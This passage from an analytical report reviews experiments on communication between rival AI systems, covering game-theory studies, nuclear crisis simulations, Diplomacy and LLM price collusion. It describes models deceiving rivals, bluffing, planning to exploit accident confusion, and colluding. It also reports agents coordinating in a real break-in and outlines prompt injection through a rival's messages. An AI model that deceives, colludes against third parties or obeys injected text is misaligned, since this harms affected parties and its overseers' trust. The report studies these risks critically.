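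The models received the same words in both columns, so a lack of information can't explain the collapse in cooperation. El Mir and colleagues suggest that the models informed of the restriction treated the players they couldn't hear from as a risk. This is reasonable because a single player hunting hare makes the hunt fail for everyone else. The other models may have cooperated only because they had no sign that anyone was missing.

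However, the prompt in the second column also left out the number of players, and cooperation differed between the columns even when everyone could see everything, so some of the effect comes from the wording. The rest of the effect could also arise at the shoal, where B's system may discount a friendly message from some of A's drones if it can tell that others are not on the channel.

In a further test, one of the four always announced "stag" and then hunted a hare. The others chose the stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% by the fifth. The stag hunt could never succeed with a liar in the group, so the honest models earned an average of 1.5 per round, half what they would have earned by always choosing the hare. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually stopped cooperating for good after the first betrayal, while Qwen and Llama usually kept trying and lost much more, so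 a rival who knew which model it was facing could choose how long to keep lying.

### Steady behaviour and peaceful behaviour

In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lorè and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In one version, each model could send the other a sentence before every round. They ran 100 games for each of four models in each of six settings, such as business or international relations.

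They measured how stable cooperation was, not how common it was. For each group of games, they calculated the share of models that cooperated in each round, fitted a smooth curve to the ten values, and measured how far the values strayed from it. A group in which 10% of models cooperate in every round gets a perfect score, while a group that swings between 40% and 90% gets a poor one, even though more of its models cooperate in every round.

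Messages made behaviour significantly steadier in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and setting. Lorè and Heydari argue that even a bad pattern is easier to correct if it is predictable. This is plausible for a developer who can adjust the system, but predictability is less reassuring to a rival that the system consistently attacks.

There were exceptions. When the researchers turned off the randomness in the models' word choice, two models that had been perfectly steady in the "social" setting became less steady when they could exchange messages. In networks of 50 models, some models were more erratic with one-word messages than with no messages.

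A follow-up, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), did measure how much the models cooperated. It added the stag hunt, a version of chicken, and a game called Harmony, in which cooperating is always best. Messages raised the share of cooperative choices by 18 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game. They also cut the rate at which models changed their choice between rounds from 64% to 19%. With the international-relations wording, messages made behaviour significantly steadier in 13 of 16 model-game combinations and less steady in none.

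Much of the gain in steadiness came from two models that switched constantly without messages. Qwen changed its choice after every round in 92% of its games, and Granite did so in 83%. They did this even in Harmony, where no sensible strategy involves constant switching. Lorè and colleagues note that a tendency to avoid repeating the last answer would produce this pattern. Messages largely stopped the switching, but a larger model without this tendency would have less to gain. The other two models, Gemma and Falcon, changed their choices only 14 and 8 percentage points less often with messages.

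The follow-up also tested whether the content mattered, by replaying decisions with the partner's message swapped for unrelated text. In Falcon, the unrelated text steadied the next choice as much as the real message did. In Qwen, it had a little over half the effect. When the unrelated text was labelled as the partner's message, all four models were less steady than they were with no message. So some models respond to what a message contains, while others may become steadier just because the prompt has more text. These tests measured only steadiness, so they don't show how much of the rise in cooperation depended on the content.

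### More survival and more fighting

In the games so far, a model can only attack or hold. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studies a more complex conflict, in which 20 copies of GPT-5 Mini each manage factories, green technology and weapons. A model can attack a neighbour that has fewer weapons and seize its factories. Industry and surplus weapons use up a shared natural resource, and everyone loses if it runs out. The researchers falsely told the models that they could restore the resource.

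In some runs, the models could declare to their neighbours whom they would attack next, or that they would attack nobody:

| | No declarations | Declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in extinction | 40% | 7% |
| Models that survived, on average | 65% | 35% |
| Attacks per run | 303 | 334 |

Declarations made the group much more likely to last to the end, but fewer of its members survived. Bhandary and colleagues conclude that the channel reorganised the conflict without suppressing it. The fighting may have helped to preserve the resource, because battles destroy weapons on both sides and eliminated models no longer consume anything.

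The extra fighting may partly be a result of avoiding extinction, because a run stops early if the resource runs out, and longer runs leave more time for attacks and eliminations. The survival rate also seems to count models that no rival had eliminated by the time the resource ran out, even though everyone had then lost. Of the 48 preliminary runs without information about neighbours, 39 ended in extinction, yet the average survival rate was 55%.

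The researchers then told some models that they were allowed to lie. Survival rose again, from 26% to 40% among models with no record of how truthful each neighbour had been, and from 32% to 47% among models with one. Attacks also rose, from 312–321 per run to about 345. Giving models the record eliminated extinction and barely changed the number of attacks. That is the more encouraging result for a communication channel between rivals, since states could keep such a record.

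Even without permission to lie, models acted differently from what they had declared 44% of the time, and with permission they did so 65% of the time. In most of these cases, the model had threatened an attack it never made or had attacked someone other than the announced target. At most about 2% of declarations were promises of peace followed by an attack. The researchers counted every mismatch as a lie, but a model that called off an attack because its target had since armed was not necessarily bluffing.

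The paper, from a June 2026 workshop, tested only one model. Its game also has 20 players who share a resource, so the gain in collective survival has no obvious equivalent between two patrols whose only common interest is that both hold back.

### When messages do nothing, or do harm

*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic comparison, but its results are the least consistent. The researchers ran 26,880 games with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large. They used the same four types of game as Lorè and colleagues and told each model to be either cooperative or selfish. The models exchanged ordinary sentences, strings of numbers with no agreed meaning, or no messages. Unlike in Chupilkin's game, both sides read the messages before choosing their moves.

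Messages changed the results of most games, but not in a predictable direction. When at least one of the two models was selfish, messages with some structure tended to reduce cooperation, although the size and even the direction of the effect depended on the model. The selfish case is more relevant to rival militaries, which are more likely to tell their systems to put their own side first than to be cooperative.

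Buscemi and colleagues also included a control that Chupilkin's experiment lacks. In some games, a program inserted random numbers in place of the other model's. In single-round games, the models' choices depended on numbers another model had written but not on the random ones. The models were therefore reacting to something in the messages, but the messages didn't reliably make them more peaceful.

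Who can read the messages may also matter. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five copies of a model decided how much to contribute to a shared pool. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each member does better by contributing nothing. On average across six models, members contributed something 59% of the time without messages, 92% with public messages and 70% with private messages only. Gemini contributed less often with private messages (31.5%) than without messages (55.5%).

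That last comparison is shaky. In a separate experiment in the same paper, also described as having no communication, Gemini paid 96% of the time. The gap between these two supposedly identical conditions is larger than the harm that Seyedin and colleagues attribute to private messages. The effect of public messages is larger and appears in several models. One exception is Qwen, which paid 62% of the time at best and broke a third of its public promises. Giving just one token out of 20 also counted as paying, so the percentages overstate how generous the models were.

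Delays in communication can also affect cooperation. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026), two models played a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the researchers varied the delay. Mutual cooperation fell as the delay grew, but recovered at still longer delays. If this holds more widely, shortening a long delay could reduce cooperation unless the delay is nearly eliminated. However, the two players had the same assigned personality and the same delay, unlike real rivals.

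### From games to deployed systems

In most of these experiments, both players were copies of one model. Copies tend to interpret a situation the same way and treat the same phrases as credible, whereas A and B would probably buy or build different systems. El Mir and colleagues mixed models and found that some stopped cooperating after one betrayal while others continued. A channel tested only between copies could fail when these two kinds of model use it with each other.

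The games also leave out the hidden facts that make the storm story hard to judge. Each model knows the rules and payoffs, and the messages are mostly promises and proposals. At the shoal, B's system has to determine why the drones turned, and a model that responds well to "let's both hold" may be bad at detecting a false weather report.

High stakes may change behaviour too. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios. Both sides cooperated in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas and 77% of the games of chicken, where the disaster that follows mutual aggression apparently deterred them. There is room for communication to increase cooperation, especially in the prisoner's dilemma, but that is also the game in which promises achieved least, both in theory and in Charness's experiment.

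There is even less evidence on AI systems facing human officers. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes communication as almost entirely untested in strategic play between people and AI. A person may interpret a promise differently when it comes from a machine, and a model trained on human conversation may act as if it will receive replies that an officer under pressure doesn't have time to write.

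The experiments are most relevant to governments that use general-purpose models, or systems built on them, because these could behave as the models did in the games. Even for them, an average across models is a poor guide. In Chupilkin's game, the same log prevented nine of GPT-5 Mini's fifteen wars but only one of GPT-5's nineteen, though both models come from the same company. A government considering a channel would have to test its own system with the instructions it will use, against several different opponents, including one that lies. It would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

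## What do language models use messages for in simulated crises?

Most of the games in the previous section offered only two moves. In a crisis simulation, a model leads a state with an army, a history and a dispute, and chooses from dozens of actions. It can threaten, reassure or lie about something specific. Most of these simulations let models exchange messages in every run, so they show how models use messages, but not whether being able to communicate makes fighting more or less likely.

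### A turn in a simulated nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960: one has better technology and more warheads, and the other has a larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played one game against a copy of itself, which makes 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides go through the same steps at the same time:

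1. The model assesses the crisis, including how honest its rival has been.
2. It predicts the rival's next action and gives its confidence in the prediction.
3. It writes a signal, which contains what it intends to do now, what it will do if the rival takes certain steps, and a public statement.
4. It chooses an action from a list of 30, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The action need not match the signal.
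5. The program reveals both actions, shifts territory from one side to the other and reduces both sides' forces.

The rival never sees the reasoning in the first two steps. The signal names a specific action, so Payne can check whether it was true. Lorè and colleagues, by contrast, prompted the models in their games not to disclose planned moves in their messages.

Payne gives two conflicting accounts of when signals arrive. In one, the signals let models communicate within a turn. In the other, which is more detailed, a model sees its rival's signal only on the next turn. If the second account is right, an announcement arrives together with the action that confirmed or contradicted it. It can change the sender's reputation, but it comes too late to warn or reassure anyone about that action. Only the conditional statements could warn or reassure, because they concern later turns.

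### How often the models did what they announced

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action was more aggressive | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action was less aggressive | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Rivals rated its signals highly credible | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Rivals rated its signals not credible | 8% | 9% | 21% |

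Rivals' ratings of each model tracked how well its actions had matched its signals, and Gemini was rated well below the other two. The models needed little insight to do this, because the program showed each one its rival's last five signals and actions and marked whether they matched. It showed major betrayals for longer.

The match rates depend heavily on Payne's scale, which gives each action a number that the models don't see. He counts a match when the action is within 50 points of the signal. A formal protest scores 3 and a border incursion 50, so a model could announce a protest, send troops across the border and still count as honest. Most neighbouring nuclear options are 75 to 150 points apart, so almost any departure from a nuclear signal counts as a mismatch.

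This affects Payne's most striking claim about deception, that Claude built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later. Claude matched its signals 84% of the time when it took low-level actions. It went beyond them 70% of the time when its actions scored between 200 and 500, and 60% of the time when they scored above 500. But the scale makes low-level signals easy to match. Sorting turns by how aggressive the action was also picks out the turns on which a model went further than it had announced, so sorting them by what the model had announced would be a fairer test.

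Claude made some misleading announcements. On the fortieth turn of one game, it signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, but instead threatened the enemy's cities and demanded surrender. It is less clear whether Claude planned such mismatches between signal and action in advance. Payne quotes some of its private reasoning as an acknowledgement of the strategy, but there Claude explains why it is going beyond the action it expects from its rival and doesn't mention going beyond its own signal.

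In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did. Its reputation for honesty did not protect it, and it lost all four of those games against the other models. Its rivals believed it and concluded that they could safely escalate. In the game of chicken, reassuring an opponent carries the same risk of encouraging it to escalate.

### A true warning that came too late

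One game shows how an earlier bluff can make a later warning less credible. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were playing a 20-turn crisis in which each had been told that losing would destroy its government. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional assault. In its private forecast for turn 19, Gemini wrote of Alpha, GPT-5.2's state: "A clear-eyed reading says Alpha is bluffing."

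On turn 19, GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes on military targets, calling this a "controlled but decisive matching move". The simulation includes random accidents that can escalate an action by up to three steps, and one of these turned the order into an all-out nuclear attack.

Payne says that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, but his figures show that its signal on turn 19 matched the action it chose. If signals became visible only on the next turn, Gemini could not have read this one before deciding. Even with the signal in view, Gemini might have dismissed it, because GPT-5.2 had just threatened to use nuclear weapons and then not used them. At the shoal, a warning from A's system could also arrive too late or be dismissed.

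GPT-5.2's earlier restraint was also a poor predictor of its behavior under a deadline. Payne reports that it crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Similarly, announcing the final period in Chupilkin's games led to war every time. However, Payne's deadline scenarios differed in other ways too. In one, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. Either way, B shouldn't assume that a system which kept its word in routine encounters will do so when its owner is about to lose.

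### Why threats achieved little

At least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 95% of Payne's games. Claude crossed it in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. These figures may slightly overstate the use of weapons, since two of the options above the threshold are threats against cities, not attacks. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action that an accident escalated.

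The models also made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The rival de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 and Claude only 34, with almost the same success rate. Payne concludes that threats provoke escalation more often than they obtain compliance. But the other 73% include cases in which the rival carried on as before. The study also lacks a comparison with similar turns on which nobody made a threat, so the threats may have helped, done harm or changed nothing.

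The rules gave the models good reason to ignore each other's words. The side that takes the more aggressive action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gains enough territory wins. Threats against cities gain much less territory until someone has used a nuclear weapon. The models could make eight kinds of concession, from symbolic gestures to surrender, but none ever did. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may be responsible. A simpler explanation is that a concession loses territory under these rules. In this respect the game resembles the prisoner's dilemma more than the stag hunt.

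In passages that Payne quotes, all three models considered exploiting the confusion after an accident instead of admitting it. Gemini planned to benefit from looking more reckless than it was, and Claude noted that its own accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move. Accidents should have been the best opportunity for an honest message, because only the side that suffered one knew that it hadn't chosen the action, and it could say so in its public statement. B's system therefore can't assume that A's system will report a fault just because it is able to, and A's government would have to instruct it to do so.

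### An earlier simulation that removed the messages

The main earlier study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Eight nations, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day, a nation could take up to three actions from a list of 27 and send any number of messages, privately to one nation or publicly to all. The program revealed everyone's actions and messages at the end of each day.

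The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Newer models have replaced all five. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated to some degree, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average daily score per nation rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4-Base was the most violent and once gave "I just want to have peace in the world" as its reason for a full nuclear attack.

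Friendly messages often accompanied military preparations. On the second day of one GPT-4 run, the nation called Purple urged its rival Orange to stop its aggressive posturing, opened peace negotiations and told the world that it supported peace. Both nations also expanded their armies that day. Purple may have been sincere, but as in any security dilemma, Orange could see the new forces without being able to verify the motive behind them.

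Rivera and colleagues, unlike Payne, tested the effect of removing messages. As one of several checks on their method, they took messages off the list of actions and ran the peaceful opening scenario ten more times with each of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. The average escalation score did not change significantly for any of the three models.

This is only weak evidence that messages don't matter. Scores varied so much between runs that the test could easily have missed a change of a fifth for GPT-3.5, a third for GPT-4 or half for Claude 2. The nations also lost only their free-form messages, and could still criticise each other publicly, negotiate and form alliances. And because there was no initial crisis, messages had no particular misunderstanding to correct. A better test would begin with an ambiguous act, such as the drones' turn at the shoal, and let only some of the nations explain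 themselves.

### Is it the model or its instructions?

League and Dawson ran a wargame between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. They expected the AI players to escalate, as models had in studies by Payne and by Rivera and colleagues. But when the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear use.

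League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the objectives in a game rather than the models' dispositions. Others, including the analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, blame training texts that contain much more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't distinguish between these explanations. Their players also described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, which could have affected the results too. One of Rivera and colleagues' checks offers some support for League and Dawson's suggestion. GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions when the nations had no specific goals, but the same change made no clear difference to GPT-4 or Claude 2.

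If League and Dawson are right, knowing which model A uses tells B little about whether to believe the model's messages. B needs to know what A has told the model to achieve. A could disclose those instructions, but B would again need proof that A's system was using them.

In their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model seemed to be reproducing history instead of responding to the situation. If A's system did the same in a crisis, its threats might reflect Cold War history more than A's intentions. The language of the games may also affect the results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all of Payne's games were in English and asks whether the cultural associations of another language could make models more restrained.

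Simple changes to a system's settings can reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated Rivera and colleagues' peaceful scenario with a small model from the French company Mistral, running each version ten times. They changed either the prompt or the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is:

| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
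|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Model first considers how to balance its goals against the risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Model first considers how to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that an owner can make a system calmer, and a lower temperature also made the scores vary less between runs. A rival can better judge the next message from a system that behaves more consistently. However, the rival can't see the temperature or the prompt, and the owner could change either overnight.

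All eight nations in each run also had the same settings, so the study shows that calming every nation's system makes the simulated world calmer. It doesn't test whether a state would be safe if it calmed only its own system. GPT-5.2's losses in Payne's open-ended games suggest that a restrained system may do badly against unrestrained rivals.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with human experts, and its first version drew on 107 national security specialists. The experts played a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and the researchers had language models simulate the same teams. The models agreed with the experts on many broad choices, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. An officer on B's side who reads a message from A's system as if a cautious colleague had written it may therefore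 misjudge what will follow.

The models also behaved much the same whether the prompt described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. So A could truthfully tell B that it had given its system a peaceful character, and the system might still act no differently. Elbaum and Panter's prompts may have worked better because they told the model to think about de-escalation before acting, instead of giving it a personality.

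### Promises and lies in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy offers more evidence on whether models keep their word. Seven players control the European powers just before the First World War. They negotiate, often in private, and then submit their moves simultaneously. Their promises aren't binding, and since only one player can win, every alliance is likely to end in betrayal.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) studied Cicero, a program by Meta that combines a language model with a separate system for planning moves. In about two dozen games with people, Cicero won nearly every time because of its tactics. It was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players, who could reliably tell that it was a machine.

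The researchers also varied the channel in 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages. Depending on the game, these were ordinary sentences, messages restricted to moves, or random messages from old games. The most useful kind gained a player only 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than random messages did, a difference well within the margin of error. Playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 more. So the content of the messages barely helped Cicero win. The researchers didn't measure whether the content changed how much the players fought, and a channel could affect that without favouring either side.

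They count a commitment as broken whenever a player agrees to a move and then doesn't make it, even if the player never intended to deceive. In one of their examples, Germany promises England to move to Sweden, but then moves to Denmark to defend itself against France without telling England. Cicero bases its messages on the moves it is planning at the time, so it could mislead another player by changing its plan. The same could happen at the shoal if A's system honestly promises to be back on its loop in ninety seconds and then finds a better route. The two sides could reduce this risk by agreeing that a system must report any change to a plan it has announced.

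More recent general-purpose models can play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), models made promises, schemed and betrayed each other. In one test, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the researchers told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a particular method. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reasoning or appeals to fairness and empathy. A small model, Mistral-Small, played all of Turkey's targets, so other models may be harder to persuade. The test also counted a success when a target stopped listing Turkey as an enemy, whether or not it stopped attacking.

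Another comparison by Duffy and colleagues suggests that talking can restrain a strong player. OpenAI's o3 kept good relations with other powers even as its army grew. It did significantly better than Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, when they played without messages, but the two scored about the same with them. The researchers suggest that friendly relations made o3 less likely to take territory from its allies. If so, communication reduced aggression, but messages may instead have helped Kimi-K2, and there were only 20 games per model in each version.

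If models can lie, their rivals need a way to detect it. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) shows that judging messages by their wording works badly. When the researchers asked a small language model directly whether messages in the game Diplomacy were deceptive, it flagged nearly half of them. A system that flagged so many messages would reject many honest reassurances and might bring back the fear that communication was meant to reduce.

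The researchers then tried comparing the moves proposed in each message with the moves that Cicero's planning system predicted the sender would make if nobody had talked. B's system could test the storm story in a similar way, by estimating what A would gain from attacking now and checking whether the drones' path makes sense for a detour. But Cicero can make useful predictions because Diplomacy has fixed rules and a known goal, while B's system would have to predict the moves of a rival whose goals are unknown.

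## Can an open channel be used to collude or to attack?

In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union, until then bitter enemies, promised not to attack each other. A secret protocol to the treaty divided eastern Europe between them, and within a month both had invaded Poland. The talks postponed war between the two countries by nearly two years, but also made it easier for them to attack Poland.

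Any peace between two rivals is a form of coordination, and they can use the same messages to coordinate against a third party. That third party suffers because the rivals have come to terms, whereas the one in Baliga and Sjöström's model of provocation profits by setting two rivals against each other. Hammond and colleagues list collusion separately from conflict because in collusion the cooperation itself is the problem.

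### A joint attack on a third state

Suppose a third state, C, has an outpost on the shoal that neither A nor B could capture alone. A's and B's systems each decide whether to attack it. Each cell gives the payoffs of A, B and C in that order, and the numbers are again only illustrative:

| | B holds | B attacks C |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 0, 0, 0 | 0, −6, −2 |
| A attacks C | −6, 0, −2 | 3, 3, −10 |

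Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will attack. Attacking earns A an average of 3p − 6(1 − p) and holding earns nothing, so A should attack only if p is above two thirds. This game is a stag hunt, with C as the target. Without a channel, neither A nor B has much reason to expect the other to attack at the same time, so C is fairly safe. With a channel, A's system can propose a time and B's can accept. A and B then attack together and gain 6 in total, while C loses 10.

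In this version, A gains nothing by proposing an attack and then staying at home, so Aumann's objection to promises doesn't protect C. But real rivals may want each other to lose. If B's failed attack is worth 2 to A, A has a motive to make a false proposal, and it should join the attack only if it is at least six-sevenths sure that B will too. If B's defeat is worth more than 3 to A, A would break any agreement to attack, and B should ignore the proposal. The hostility between A and B therefore helps protect C, and a channel that builds trust between them weakens that protection.

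C is better off if it can use the channel too. It could pay A 4 to stay out, and B would not attack alone. B could offer A all of B's share of the gains, which would bring A's total to 6, but C has 10 to lose and can still outbid B. However, A may start threatening attacks just to collect the payment.

Chupilkin ran some games with three models and others with messages, but none with both, so that experiment can't show whether models would use a channel this way. Most of the evidence comes from markets.

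### How firms agree on a price and keep to it

A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to keep prices high. Keeping prices high is like holding fire, and undercutting is like attacking, so peace between the firms means their customers pay more.

A cartel has to agree on a price and then stop its members from cheating. *Equilibrium Transition and Cartel Formation* (2026), a study of a cartel among Chile's pharmacy chains, shows how hard agreeing on a price can be. Price records show 42 failed attempts to coordinate a price increase between 6 November and 8 December 2007, each on a single medicine. One chain, Salcobrand, started 39 of them. A chain that raises its price first loses customers until the others follow. Go-betweens also passed proposed prices and dates between the chains, and a shared date helps because all the chains can then raise their prices at once.

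Cheating is hard to stop if firms can't see each other's prices. In a model the economist George Stigler proposed in 1964, each firm sees only its own sales. After a bad month, it can't tell whether a rival secretly cut its price or customers simply bought less. *On communication and collusion*, by Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna, identifies conditions under which firms in this model can collude almost perfectly with cheap talk but always fall well short of that without it.

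The method works because firms' sales tend to rise and fall together while their prices are equal. Suppose each of two firms is equally likely to have a good or bad month, and their results match 90% of the time if both keep to the agreed price. If one firm secretly cuts its price, it gains 15. The other then has a bad month 60% of the time, and the cheat can no longer tell from its own sales what kind of month the other had. A price war costs each firm 60.

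If a firm starts a price war after every bad month, cheating raises the chance of a price war from 50% to 60%. That costs the cheat 6 on average, so cheating pays. Now suppose both firms report their results at the same moment and start a price war only if the reports differ. Honest firms then start a price war 10% of the time. A cheat does best by always reporting a bad month, but the reports still differ 40% of the time, so cheating costs it 18 on average and no longer pays. Nobody can check the reports, but an honest firm has no reason to lie, because the true report is the one most likely to match the other firm's.

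*Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion* (Spector, 2020) finds that firms can also use self-reported sales to correct unexpected swings in market share, so they need fewer price wars. Two navies could similarly keep a truce by comparing reports before they treat a lost drone as an attack. The method works equally well for agreements that help outsiders and those that harm them.

*When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) points out that each firm gains when its rivals charge more, which tempts it to mislead them by misreporting its own demand. In the paper's model, informative messages become harder to sustain as the number of firms grows.

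### People in laboratory markets

Experiments with people mostly confirm that talking helps sellers. In *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, Fonseca and Normann compared markets with different numbers of firms, with and without communication. Talking raised profits in markets of every size, and most in medium-sized ones. Normann (2012) told a seminar in Copenhagen that the firms also kept colluding after the researchers disabled communication. Closing a channel may therefore fail to stop collusion if the parties have already used it to reach an understanding.

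Small markets gain less partly because two firms can often keep prices up without talking. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, found this by comparing markets with two, four and six firms. They suggest that firms in small markets may not bother to form a cartel.

The content of the messages also matters. *Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thoni, 2020) distinguishes hard information about past behaviour, which the parties can in principle verify, from soft information about a firm's plans. Hard information raised prices only slightly, while soft information raised them substantially.

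### Language models that set prices

Language models can keep prices high without a communication channel. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. The agents saw each other's past prices but could not send messages, and they were told only to maximise long-run profit. They settled above the competitive price in both versions, each with 21 runs. In the version whose instructions stressed profit and did not mention undercutting, they earned nearly as much as a monopolist would.

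Fish and colleagues then reset the games to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes to itself with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and the agent set substantially higher prices. The prospect of retaliation therefore seems to be part of the reason these agents don't cut prices, as it would be part of the reason two patrols that deter each other don't attack.

High prices alone don't prove that anyone would retaliate. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested this by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and comparing the other agent's reactions in the two versions. GPT-5.2 matched the cut in full, whereas a firm interested only in its current profit would have followed about 37% of it. It was the only one of nine prompted pricing agents that punished cuts. Even so, only two of its eight markets settled at cartel-like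 prices, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. (Tran and Yu ran these markets for 100 periods, and prices in two of them were still falling at the end.)

Prices can rise even when sellers cannot retaliate against a price cut. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) let simple learning programs set prices and varied whether each one kept the same partner. Keeping the same partner raised profits, averaged over training, by 27% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. Prices rose about as much when the programs could not see the rival's price and so could not punish a cut. Some agents also had a message channel, but in a check the senders wrote the same sentence regardless of market conditions.

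These results weaken the case for blaming a channel, because some collusion happens without one. To see what messages add, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, ran a market with five buyers and five sellers. All were language models, and the competitive price was 90. They ran ten sessions in which the sellers could message each other and ten in which they couldn't. In further sessions they told the sellers that an overseer was reading the messages, or that their company would shut them down if profit margins fell:

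| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 |
| Messages, overseer | 86.24 | 365 |
| Messages, pressure for profit | 96.26 | 378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | 96.16 | 450 |

When the sellers could send messages, they coordinated more and asked for higher and more similar prices. But the average trade price rose by less than 3, within the margin of error, and total profit fell, presumably because buyers refused more offers.

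Tran and Yu found an even wider gap between what models said and what they did. They had two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, trade an asset whose value both knew, and let them send one short message per period. Between 79% and 84% of the messages proposed acting together, excluding those that announced a value of zero. But over half proposed trading more, whereas a cartel would have traded less because large orders move the price against the traders. None threatened to punish a trader for deviating, and when the researchers forced one trader to deviate, the other did not respond. An inspector who read only the messages would have wrongly reported a cartel.

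Collusion also gets harder with more parties. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language-model sellers took an average of 195 rounds to begin colluding steadily, three took 208 and four took 542. Five sellers never did so within 1,000 rounds. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), prices ranged from near-monopoly to competitive, depending on how the agents were deployed. Agents that saw rivals' prices and a summary of past prices tended towards the competitive end, so more information about a rival does not always help agents collude.

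Collusion can benefit an outsider. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) describes markets of five firms run by GPT-4, in which the four largest held back production and the smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more than it would have under competition. All five profited from the higher price. A small state might similarly benefit from a truce between two large neighbours, unless they agreed to divide its territory between them.

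Outside the laboratory, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages, and many of them joined the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The incident is a warning that agents may coordinate an attack, but it isn't evidence that rivals' systems would join forces, because these agents belonged to one developer and were not adversaries.

### A rival's text as a way in

A's system can misuse the channel without B's agreement by using its messages to attack B's system. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a rival's message as text in the same input. It is more likely than a human officer to mistake the rival's message for an order, or to change its behaviour because of something in the text that a person would ignore. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) lists hostile text that spreads from one agent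 to another among the expected threats from systems that talk freely.

B's system can protect itself from a lie, such as the false storm story, by not believing it, but that won't protect it from text like this, which can work without persuading it of anything.

Tran and Yu documented a mild example. They added a line with a "reference price" below the competitive level to the prompts of nineteen trained pricing agents. The line did not tell the agents to charge that price, but twelve of them kept to it instead of the price they had learned to set. These were very small models, and the line was part of the prompt, not a message from a rival. Larger models may be harder to sway, and their developers can train them to treat outside text with suspicion. But B would need to test this against people who are trying to sway the models. If copies of one model direct all of B's patrols, a text that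 works on one of them will probably work on the others.

### Inspection and restricted formats

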